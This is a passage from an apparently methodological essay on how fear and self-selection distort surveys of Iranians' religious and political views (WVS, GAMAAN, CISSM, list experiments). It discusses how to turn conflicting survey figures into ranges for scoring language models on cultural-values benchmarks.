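People without access to circumvention tools can't explain the whole gap either. If 85% of Iranians are online and 84% of those use such tools, about 29% of the population is out of reach. Even if all of them considered religion very important, and 22.2% of everyone else did, the national figure would be about 44%, still 25 points below the WVS figure.

That leaves fear and political selection among people GAMAAN could reach, and the two surveys can't separate them. Let t be the true share who consider religion very important, and f the share of everyone else who falsely said so in the WVS. Let k be how many times as likely those less religious people are to end up in GAMAAN's weighted sample. If opinion didn't change between 2020 and February 2022, all of these combinations fit both surveys:

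| True share (t) | False answers in the WVS (f) | Selection into GAMAAN (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0 | 5.1 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| 31% | 0.56 | 1 |

If the WVS is right (top row), GAMAAN's sample is very unusual. If GAMAAN is right (bottom row), more than half of less religious Iranians lied to the WVS. The middle rows are more plausible than either extreme because they require only a moderate amount of each error.

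### Fear and self-expression without an interviewer

Anonymity did not make everyone willing to answer. When GAMAAN asked in June 2026 whether people had joined that January's street protests, which the authorities had put down with mass killings, 25% said yes, 50% said no, and 25% said they didn't know or preferred not to answer. Maleki acknowledges that the last group's answers may reflect fear. If everyone else was honest and the sample is representative, the share who protested is between 25% and 50%.

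Maleki estimates that 25% corresponds to 14 million people, but notes that this may include brief or local participation. The figure could also change a lot depending on who chose to take the survey. If protesters were three times as likely as others to take it, the true share who would say yes would be about 10%, or 5.6 million people.

People may also use an anonymous survey to make a statement. In the 2020 survey, 7.7% identified as Zoroastrian, a follower of Iran's main religion before Islam. That would be about 3.6 million adults, many times more than scholars of Iranian Zoroastrianism have recorded. Stausberg, Tamimi Arab and Maleki (2023) suggest in *Survey Zoroastrians* that a survey beyond the government's control let people express an identity they aspired to, tied to nationalism and pride in Iran's heritage. These answers may be sincere in a sense, but an AI model that treated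 them as literal would overestimate the number of Zoroastrians in Iran by millions.

*The secular-religious divide in Iran* compares the 2020 survey with surveys from December 2022 and July 2023. Over the three surveys, GAMAAN recruited through social media, circumvention tools and satellite television. About half of respondents chose labels such as "atheist", "none" or "spiritual". This makes it less likely that one unusual recruitment channel produced the 2020 result, but all these channels could attract the same kind of person.

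Political answers have been less stable. Support for regime change as a precondition for any other change was 42% in February 2022, 60% in December 2022 and 40% in February 2024. The December 2022 survey took place during nationwide protests and was the only one of the three for which GAMAAN worked with satellite channels. Iranians' support for regime change may have risen during the protests and then fallen, or the channels may have brought in viewers who favored it more than most Iranians did.

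### The case for telephone polls

The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), part of the University of Maryland, has surveyed Iranians regularly since 2014 and gets results much closer to those of conventional surveys. IranPoll, a Toronto company, dials random landline numbers in all 31 provinces, randomly selects an adult in each household to interview, and calls back up to three times. CISSM's *Methodological Note to “Trump’s Regime Change Fantasies Never Stood a Chance”*, published in May 2026, defends this approach.

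Random dialling has an advantage because the people who run the survey choose whom to approach. *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) reports that 50% of those selected for the autumn 2025 poll took part. An online survey that shows users an invitation may well get a tenth of that rate.

Iran International, a Persian-language outlet based outside Iran, called IranPoll's 60% response rate in an earlier survey implausibly high and put a realistic rate at between 5% and 30%. Good fieldwork could explain part of the difference. So could fear, since people who suspect that the caller works for the state may think it safer to answer politely than to hang up. A high response rate reduces the risk of selection bias but doesn't make people more honest.

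CISSM also points to Gallup, which interviewed Iranians by telephone in August 2021. A month later, CISSM's own results on Raisi's job approval and on confidence in him were within four points of Gallup's. This is good evidence that both polls measured the same thing consistently, but respondents in both could have hidden their views out of fear. If 40% truly approve of the president and half of the rest pretend to, both polls will show 70% approval.

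Another argument is that respondents don't simply recite the official line. In September 2021, only 3.1% gave answers that fully matched the government's stated positions, and the rest gave at least one answer strongly at odds with state media. In three surveys in 2019, between 2.0% and 5.7% matched fully.

This rules out a population that always repeats the official line, but it misses people who lie out of fear on only some questions. If each respondent had a 70% chance of giving the official answer to each of ten questions, independently of the others, only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, would give it every time, even if most of the official answers were insincere. A frightened respondent could complain honestly about the economy, lie only about the Supreme Leader, and still count among the 96.9%. In autumn 2025, 71% called the economy bad, so such complaints were common and probably fairly safe.

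CISSM tested for fear more directly in that poll. When asked outright, 52% said they trusted the authorities of the Islamic Republic, while two list experiments estimated 44.1% and 46.5%. Gallagher and colleagues attribute the gap of 5 to 8 points to reluctance to express distrust. A typical list experiment with 1,000 respondents has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true gap could be near zero or close to 20. Artificial deflation could also explain the entire gap. Still, the results don't support the idea that fear accounts for most of the trust people express by telephone.

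When the pollsters asked how people in Iran feel about voicing political opinions, 22% said people were generally afraid, 35% said they were comfortable, and 43% said something in between. Gallagher and colleagues take this as a sign that reluctance exists but isn't a strong mass phenomenon. Some frightened people may have been afraid to say so. But the 22% were very outspoken on other questions, and only 6% of them said they trusted the authorities, so the telephone sample does include opponents, some of whom answer openly.

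Using landlines might also bias the sample, since only about 55% of Iranian households have one. CISSM drew a quarter of its March 2023 sample from mobile numbers and found only two minor differences between mobile and landline respondents. But with roughly 250 mobile and 750 landline respondents, the difference between two percentages has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the comparison could easily miss moderate differences. Gallup now uses both, with about 30% of interviews done by mobile phone, according to *The Islamic Republic of Iran 2024 Methodology* (2025).

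### Two pictures of autumn 2025

GAMAAN and CISSM both surveyed Iranians after the country's 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. CISSM's interviewers worked from 13 to 23 September and again from 11 to 13 October, according to *Iranian Public Opinion Soon after the Twelve-Day War* (2025). GAMAAN's online survey, reported in *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025), ran between those two periods, from 24 to 28 September, so changing opinion can hardly explain why their results differ.

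| Topic | CISSM, by telephone | GAMAAN, online |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A slim majority wanted them | 36% wanted them, 49% did not |
| Uranium enrichment | 75% called a permanent end unacceptable | 47% would stop it to prevent another war, 36% would not |
| Missiles | About 80% called developing them very important | 46% said they had made Iran safer, 43% disagreed |
| Israel's war aims | About a third said Israel and the US had achieved theirs | 51% said Israel had achieved its aims |

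Wording explains some of the difference between the CISSM and GAMAAN results. CISSM asked about enrichment as a demand in negotiations with the United States, while GAMAAN presented stopping enrichment as a way to avoid war. GAMAAN also asked what "the Islamic Republic" should do, which may prompt its opponents to think of the government rather than the country.

Fear seems to explain the nuclear answers less well than it explains the answers about trust in the authorities. Among the 22% who told CISSM that Iranians are afraid to speak, 60% wanted to rebuild or expand the nuclear programme after the war. These people had just criticised the system openly, so they are unlikely to have given a hawkish answer only to please it. GAMAAN may be missing people who dislike the government but want a strong national defence.

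*How to measure “non-public” opinions*, a 2022 conference paper, reports gaps of about 50 points between GAMAAN's results and those of the WVS, Gallup and IranPoll on several sensitive questions. The conventional surveys' results closely resembled the answers of government supporters within GAMAAN's sample. This would be equally expected if opponents imitated supporters when speaking to an interviewer, or if most Iranians were supporters and GAMAAN's sample included too few of them.

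IranPoll already uses most of the methods a better test would need. It sometimes recruits a random sample by telephone and then gives each person an anonymous survey link. IranPoll says this reduces the pressure to give acceptable answers, but it prefers ordinary telephone interviews because fewer people complete the online version and about 20% of Iranians don't use the internet. Researchers could recruit internet users by telephone and randomly assign half to answer by telephone and half through the link. If nearly everyone in both halves took part, the two groups would be comparable, and any difference in their answers would come from the survey method. Some people in the online half would still worry because IranPoll had called their number. *Anonymity Sampling*, which presents GAMAAN's approach, distinguishes a promise of confidentiality from anonymity in this way.

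### Online panels in China and Russia

Unlike GAMAAN's surveys, most online surveys in China use a company's panel of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for money. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) describes some of them as effectively professional respondents who may rush through without taking the questions seriously. The panels contain too many young, urban and educated people, and often too many members of the Communist Party. The excess of party members probably biases results in the opposite direction from the bias critics suspect in Iran.

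These panels also offer less protection, because the company has an account for each respondent and has to pay them. Truex notes that people who click on a survey link never learn who the researchers are or whether the government can see their answers. Some may also treat the questionnaire as an exam with correct answers, since Chinese schools test students on Party ideology.

Chinese respondents are therefore not much more critical online than face to face. About 94% of respondents to the 2020 online surveys said they supported Xi Jinping, and 92% of respondents to the face-to-face WVS in 2012–13 said they trusted the central government. The questions and years differ, but if removing the interviewer were enough to remove fear, the online figure should have been clearly lower. Measured support fell only when researchers used list experiments.

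Chinese online surveys can still reveal disagreement when the questions are less direct. Truex describes a study by Pan and Xu of more than 460,000 responses to a popular 50-question online quiz about politics, economics and society. People who had gained from market reform tended to favour political liberalisation, while those who had lost tended to favour authoritarian rule and traditional values. The respondents were volunteers, so the results don't measure how common each view is. They could help check whether a language model combines opinions in the way Chinese people do.

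In Russia, the online results fit better with the idea that people feel freer without an interviewer. Buckley and colleagues found 56% support for Vladimir Putin in their online survey of August 2021, whether they asked directly or used a list experiment. Two months earlier, 69% had told Levada's face-to-face interviewers that they supported him. The match between the list and direct results suggests that online respondents weren't hiding much. But the online survey covered different regions and people, so the 13-point difference could be due to selection as well as candour.

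For minorities, online panels help very little. Truex says he has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs.

### Shutdowns, bots and repeat respondents

An online survey depends on a network that the government controls. Iran cut off the internet nationwide for 88 days during the protests and war of 2026, and GAMAAN could not have run a normal survey in that time. In June it had to ask people to recall what they had thought before the war, which is less reliable than asking them at the time. The shutdown may also have changed who was available to survey. In 2024 Maleki estimated that Psiphon had between 5 and 11 million daily users in Iran, but after access returned in 2026 his estimate was 3 to 5 million.

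Anonymity makes it hard to know who is answering. Maleki included a question to catch bots and people clicking at random, and he removed inconsistent answers. More than 33,000 people completed the questionnaire, including some abroad, and 31,450 remained. Such checks catch careless respondents and simple programs, but a government employee filling in the survey repeatedly would pass them, and so would a modern language model. Psiphon distributes the link only inside Iran, which helps, but anyone who receives it can use Psiphon too.

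Honest repeat respondents are also a problem. In June 2026, 23% of respondents said they had taken part in earlier GAMAAN surveys, and Maleki finds it reassuring that most had not. But his target population is about 56 million people, so even if earlier surveys had reached a million different Iranians, they would make up less than 2% of a random sample. People who answer one GAMAAN survey are evidently far more likely than others to answer the next, perhaps because they use Psiphon constantly or because they enjoy giving their political opinions. A random invitation therefore leaves plenty of room for self-selection, though this doesn't prove that the sample leans towards the opposition.

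Iran's presidential election of June 2024 offers a rough outside check on GAMAAN's surveys. About ten days beforehand, 22% of GAMAAN's respondents said they would definitely vote and 12% were undecided. Official turnout in the first round was about 40%, more than both groups combined. Either GAMAAN's sample had too few voters, or many people changed their minds late, or the authorities inflated the count. GAMAAN did get the order of the three leading candidates right.

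### Whom AI projects can recruit

Projects that collect people's opinions for AI have more trouble reaching people under authoritarian rule than pollsters do. None of the participants in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, lived in China or Russia. Companies that survey their own users face a similar limit, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially offer their chatbots in China, Russia or Iran. People there who use a circumvention tool to reach them may appear to be somewhere else.

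China is the easiest of these countries to survey because it already has commercial panels, though their members are paid and identifiable. Russia has online panels as well as Levada's interviewers. American legal restrictions make surveys in Iran harder still. CISSM works through IranPoll, which has an export control licence, and an American AI developer would probably need a similar arrangement.

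GAMAAN's method would suit a short questionnaire better than a project like PRISM, whose participants hold conversations with several models and rate the replies. People who spend an hour on this usually expect to be paid, and it is hard to pay someone without learning who they are. Written conversations can also reveal who wrote them, a risk that ticking boxes avoids.

Existing anonymous surveys cover few of the questions that AI benchmarks use. Maleki's June 2026 report compares only four WVS questions, those about family, friends, work and religion. The February 2022 survey also included the WVS questions about ways of governing a country, and 88% considered a democratic system good, 37% a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, 28% a system under religious law and 16% army rule. Researchers can request GAMAAN's data, so a developer could build full answer distributions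 for these questions, but most of the 143 questions in Libovický's comparison would have no anonymous Iranian answers.

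## Building one target from several imperfect sources

In the World Values Survey (WVS), 69% of Iranians called religion very important in their lives, compared with 22% in GAMAAN's anonymous online survey of June 2026. A researcher testing a language model on this question could pick one figure, average the two, or treat them as the ends of a range that probably contains the truth. Benchmarks usually use one figure. Libovický's overview of earlier studies has a column for each study's "gold" survey data, meaning the human answers that count as correct in that study.

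None of the benchmarks discussed so far uses a range, so the procedure below is an illustration. Statisticians have already published most of the tools it needs.

### From two surveys to a range

A researcher would start by sorting the questions by how sensitive they are in a particular country. This is unusually easy in Iran, because Maleki asked his anonymous respondents four WVS questions. The two surveys differ by about 5 points on family and on friends and by less than 1 point on work, but by 47 points on religion. The researcher could class any question with a gap above, say, 10 points as sensitive. Two surveys can share an error, so agreement doesn't prove that people were honest. An unusual number of refusals should also count as a warning sign, as should a survey team's decision to drop the question in a similar country.

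The benchmark keeps the ordinary WVS result for harmless questions. It needs at least two sources with different errors for each sensitive one, preferably in opposite directions. Fear probably makes the WVS figure for religion too high, while GAMAAN's figure is probably too low because less religious people may be more eager to answer. If both guesses are right, the true figure lies between GAMAAN's 22% and the WVS's 69%. A telephone poll would add little to the WVS here, since a frightened person may give both interviewers the same false answer.

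*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen and Rambachan, 2026) proves a similar point about language models that sort cases into yes and no when nobody knows the right answer. If the models' errors can depend on one another in any way, their answers alone give no information about the true share of yes cases. Outside information about how often the models are wrong can narrow the possible range. The same applies to respondents who may all be hiding the same thing.

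Next, the researcher corrects each source as far as possible. GAMAAN's figure describes literate Iranians aged 15 and over, who make up about 90% of that age group. The figure for the whole group would be 30% if everyone in the remaining 10% considered religion very important, and 20% if none of them did. Chance error adds about 2 points either way for the WVS and 3 for GAMAAN, by Maleki's estimate. The most cautious range is therefore 17% to 72%, though the examples below use 22% and 69% to keep the arithmetic simple.

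Statistical adjustments don't reliably remove false answers. In their study of trust in Chinese officials, Li and colleagues tried matching, which compares respondents with similar traits, and multiple imputation, which replaces doubtful answers with predicted ones. They judged both inadequate for handling the bias in direct questions.

### Scoring models against a range

Let L and U be the lower and upper ends of the range, and m the share that a model predicts. The model's error is

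L − m if m is below L,
0 if m is between L and U,
m − U if m is above U.

A model that answers 40% is 29 points from the WVS and 18 points from GAMAAN, but its error is zero because its answer is inside the range. The table compares it with four other models.

| Model's answer | Points from WVS (69%) | Points from GAMAAN (22%) | Points from the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 12 | 12 |
| 30% | 39 | 8 | 0 |
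| 40% | 29 | 18 | 0 |
| 60% | 9 | 38 | 0 |
| 80% | 11 | 58 | 11 |

The model that answers 60% scores much better than the one that answers 30% if the target is the WVS, and much worse if the target is GAMAAN. If the target is an average of the two surveys, the ranking depends on how they are weighted. The 60% model scores better only if the WVS gets more than 49% of the weight, and with equal weights it leads by one point.

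*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) discusses a similar problem with texts that people can reasonably label in more than one way. Averaging over the possible labels creates a new quantity that depends on the chosen weights, while bounds show every result that a defensible set of labels could produce. Surveys differ because there is only one true share of Iranians who consider religion very important. Good evidence for one survey over the other would justify giving it more weight, but nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between a weight of 48% and one of 50%.

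The two models tie when scored against the range, and wide ranges produce many ties. A model that guessed a random number from 0 to 100 would have a 47% chance of a perfect score on this question. Its average error would be about 7 points, compared with 29 if the WVS figure were the only target. A model that answered 50% to everything would also get a perfect score here without knowing anything about Iran. A benchmark should therefore publish the width of each range next to the scores, and report harmless and sensitive questions separately. Otherwise a model could improve its overall score by giving middling answers to the hard questions.

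Scoring models by their distance to the nearest end of the range can also rank them wrongly. In the table, an answer of 10% is 12 points below the range, while an answer of 50% would be inside it. But if the true share is 25%, the first model is off by 15 points and the second by 25. One model is sure to be closer than another for every true share in the range only if the midpoint between their answers is outside the range. For example, an answer of 65% is sure to be closer than one of 95%, because their midpoint, 80%, is above the range.

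Merging answer options doesn't necessarily narrow the range. "Very important" and "rather important" together got 92% in the WVS and 38% in GAMAAN's survey, a gap of 54 points.

### Narrowing the range

If the range runs from the lowest available figure to the highest, a third survey can only widen it or leave it unchanged, which penalises researchers for collecting more evidence. They can avoid this by stating how large each source's error might be and keeping only the values of the true share that are compatible with every source.

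Suppose that between 20% and 40% of less religious Iranians falsely told the WVS that religion was very important to them. The formula for misreporting, 1 − t = (1 − r)/(1 − f), then puts the true share between 49% and 62%. Suppose also that less religious people were two to four times as likely as others to end up in GAMAAN's weighted sample. If e is the share in that sample, then

t/(1 − t) = k × e/(1 − e),

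which puts the true share between 36% and 53%. If opinion didn't change between the two surveys, only 49% to 53% fits both. The range has shrunk from 47 points to 4, and the model that answered 40% is now 9 points outside it.

These values of f and k are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If k were between 1 and 2 instead, GAMAAN's survey would imply a true share of 22% to 36%, which doesn't overlap with 49% to 62%. At least one of the assumptions would then have to be wrong. Varying an unknown such as k to see how the result changes is called *sensitivity analysis*. Anyone who published the narrow range in a benchmark would have to publish the values of f and k too, so that readers could substitute their own.

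*Improving Studies of Sensitive Topics Using Prior Evidence* uses Bayesian statistics to add earlier evidence to list experiments. It borrows from research that combines expensive random samples with cheap volunteer samples. The less reliable source gets less weight the more it disagrees with the more reliable one. In a simplified version, the more reliable estimate gets a weight of 1/s², where s is its standard error, and the other gets 1/d², where d is the gap between the two estimates.

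Suppose a list experiment estimates support for a leader at 86%, with a standard error of 4 points, and the direct question gives 90%. The gap is also 4 points, so the two get equal weight and the combined estimate is 88%. If the list estimate were 66%, the direct answer would get less than 3% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be about 67%.

This rule makes sense if the list experiment is noisy but unbiased. But list experiments in Russia understated support even for Fidel Castro by 22 points in 2021. Using the rule there would have meant relying on the list estimate and giving little weight to the direct answers, which were probably right.

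*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses simulated respondents to produce ranges for what a population thinks. The method sets the number of simulated answers by comparing the model's answers with real people's answers to similar questions. The resulting range allows for differences between the model and people, but the method assumes that people's answers are truthful, so in Iran it would give a range for what people tell interviewers.

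### Joining direct and indirect answers

Researchers can also combine methods within a single survey. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, ask everyone the direct question as well as giving them a list. They believe everyone who openly admits to the sensitive opinion, and use the list only for the rest:

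estimate = a + (1 − a)(T − C).

Here a is the share who admit it, and T and C are the average counts in the treatment and control groups among those who don't. Suppose 6% of respondents openly oppose their leader, and among the others the treatment group's average is 0.26 higher than the control group's. The estimate is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.26 ≈ 0.30, or about 30% opposition.

Aronow and colleagues tested combining direct questions with a list experiment on about 1,000 online workers and five topics, some harmless and some involving prejudice. Among those who got the direct questions first, the combined estimates had 14% to 67% lower variance than estimates from the list alone. The variance fell most on topics where many people had openly said yes, so the gain would probably be small for opposition to an authoritarian leader.

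The design lets researchers check for artificial deflation without running a separate placebo list. Among people who openly say yes, the average counts for the two lists should differ by exactly 1, because everyone in the treatment group should count the sensitive item. For the harmless topic of CNN, the difference was only 0.70, which looks like the undercounting in Russia. But the check is weak when few people say yes. For a topic where only 51 people did, the standard error of the difference was 0.28.

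The order of the questions also matters. When the lists came first, people whose list included CNN were 13 points more likely to say yes to the direct question about it. *combinedListDirect()*, a guide to software for the method, recommends randomising the order.

The main drawback under authoritarian rule is that respondents have to answer the direct question. Aronow and colleagues advise against using their own method where admitting an opinion could put people in danger. The method also assumes that nobody falsely claims to hold the sensitive opinion. Where that assumption is doubtful, Hatz and Randahl recommend simpler methods, such as subtracting one list's average from the other's.

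*Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) drops the assumption that people count truthfully. Its method needs at least three harmless questions, and estimates both how many people hold the sensitive opinion and how often people misreport. In its model, the usual subtraction is generally biased when people misreport. The method could help researchers estimate falsification rather than guess at it, provided that the model correctly describes how frightened people behave.

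*Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments* (Blair, Imai and Lyall, 2014) develops a statistical test of whether the two methods agree, and models for analysing them together. In Afghanistan, both methods showed similar patterns of support for the NATO-led force among Pashtun respondents. This is more reassuring than agreement between two list experiments, because an endorsement experiment doesn't require respondents to count. An endorsement experiment doesn't yield a percentage, so it can't supply one end of a range, but it could show whether a list experiment has ranked regions or social groups correctly.

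### Comparing corrected and uncorrected countries

If a benchmark used ranges for Iran and plain averages for Sweden, its scores for the two countries would not be comparable. A model whose answers were always 15 points too low would lose 15 points on every Swedish question, but nothing on the Iranian question about religion as long as the true share is between 37% and 69%. The model would seem to represent Iranians better than Swedes only because researchers know less about Iranians.

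Raw averages aren't really comparable across countries either. *Aligned but Flattened* uses WVS answers from China, Russia, Jordan and Morocco as well as Australia and New Zealand, so differences in its scores may partly reflect how freely people could speak. Even when people answer without fear, surveys may not compare values accurately across cultures, as *People Are Not Just Their Countries* acknowledges.

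The same procedure could be used everywhere, since people in democracies also hide some opinions and a second source there would often give a narrow range. But the width of a range also depends on how much research exists. A dictatorship with only one survey would have a range of zero width, so its people's values would seem better understood than those in countries that have been studied more.

Researchers could give such countries a default range instead. In the meta-analysis of list experiments by Blair, Coppock and Moor, an estimated 95% of true biases in questions about regime support lay between −14 and +42 points. Reported support of 90% would become a range of 48% to 100%. A range this wide would rarely separate two models, but it more fairly describes what one survey can show. Where even a default is hard to justify, a benchmark can still compare models within one country and use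 only harmless questions to compare countries.

### The assumption that dissent is the truer answer

The figure that shows the most dissent isn't necessarily correct, even where researchers expect people to be afraid. In Iran, fear can explain why a WVS figure is too high, but that doesn't show that GAMAAN's figure of 22% is right.

Most alternatives to direct interviews, including list experiments, emigrant samples and anonymous political surveys, are likely to overstate dissent. Adding more of them could keep lowering the bottom of the range without making it more accurate. Researchers should look equally hard for sources that understate dissent, such as Chinese online panels with too many Communist Party members.

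Titova, Canen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, also cite several studies suggesting that falsification is less common than people assume, including the Russian research in which direct questions may have done better than lists. In their own data on Russia from 2020 to 2025, approval of the opposition in monthly polls tended to be lower after months with more visible repression, with a correlation of −0.475. They theorize that repression makes the public think worse of activists, but fear could produce the same correlation if people became less willing to tell a pollster with ties to the government that they approved of the opposition. An analyst who always believes the more dissenting answer would choose the fear explanation without evidence for it.

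Fixing the correction rules before seeing the results would help, as would testing them on harmless questions, where a good method should find little to correct. The rules should also be able to raise the estimate of a government's support, since in some regions its supporters may be the ones who keep quiet.

### Leaving sensitive questions out

Dropping sensitive questions would be much simpler. Scores would be easier to compare across countries, and nobody would have to guess how many people lied. If the alternative is a range 47 points wide, dropping the question would lose little information about which model is better.

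Some researchers already consider models' refusals when choosing questions. Czolgowski and Iyasele based their study on a single WVS question, about the importance of God, and noted that two alternatives were more likely to trigger models' safety filters. If benchmarks drop both the questions that people are afraid to answer and those that models avoid, few questions about politics or religion may remain.

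This would silence people on subjects where they are already silenced. A model could repeat the official line on all of those subjects and still get a perfect score. It would also still answer users' questions about religion in Iran, whether or not a benchmark had tested it on that topic. Even a very wide range is enough to identify the worst errors, since a model that claimed 95% of Iranians consider religion very important would be 26 points above the top of the range.

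Developers have more reason to drop questions when training a model than when testing one, because training on a false answer makes the model repeat it. A developer could instead penalise only answers outside the range. The rest of the training data would then determine where in the range the model's answer fell, and that answer may be no better than a guess.

### Corrections made abroad

GAMAAN and IranPoll are both based abroad, so the Iranian government could dismiss their figures as foreign propaganda. A government that objects to corrections might also stop allowing international surveys, and researchers would then lose data on harmless questions too. People could also reasonably complain that outsiders would be deciding which of the country's surveys to believe, while those inside would have no say.

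Publishing a range partly addresses this, because one end of the range is the uncorrected WVS figure of 69%. Anyone who thinks respondents were honest can set f to zero and use that figure.

Domestic polls can help too. The Jerusalem Post reports that an Iranian deputy interior minister published a survey in which only about 25% of people felt there was justice and equality in the country. The government can hardly dismiss this figure as foreign, and it has little reason to exaggerate discontent. But it decides which of its surveys to publish.

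A leaked government poll is more relevant to the question about religion. Alfoneh's *Official Government Poll* reports that 72.9% of the Iranians surveyed favoured separating religion from the state and 45% opposed the mandatory hijab, so many people were evidently willing to express dissent in a government survey. Yet only 10% described themselves as nonreligious, while 43% of GAMAAN's respondents in 2026 said religion was not at all important to them. The questions and years differ, and people may be more afraid to admit a lack of faith than to criticise clerical rule. But many Iranians may want religion out of government and still consider it important in their own lives. If so, the true share could be well above 22%.
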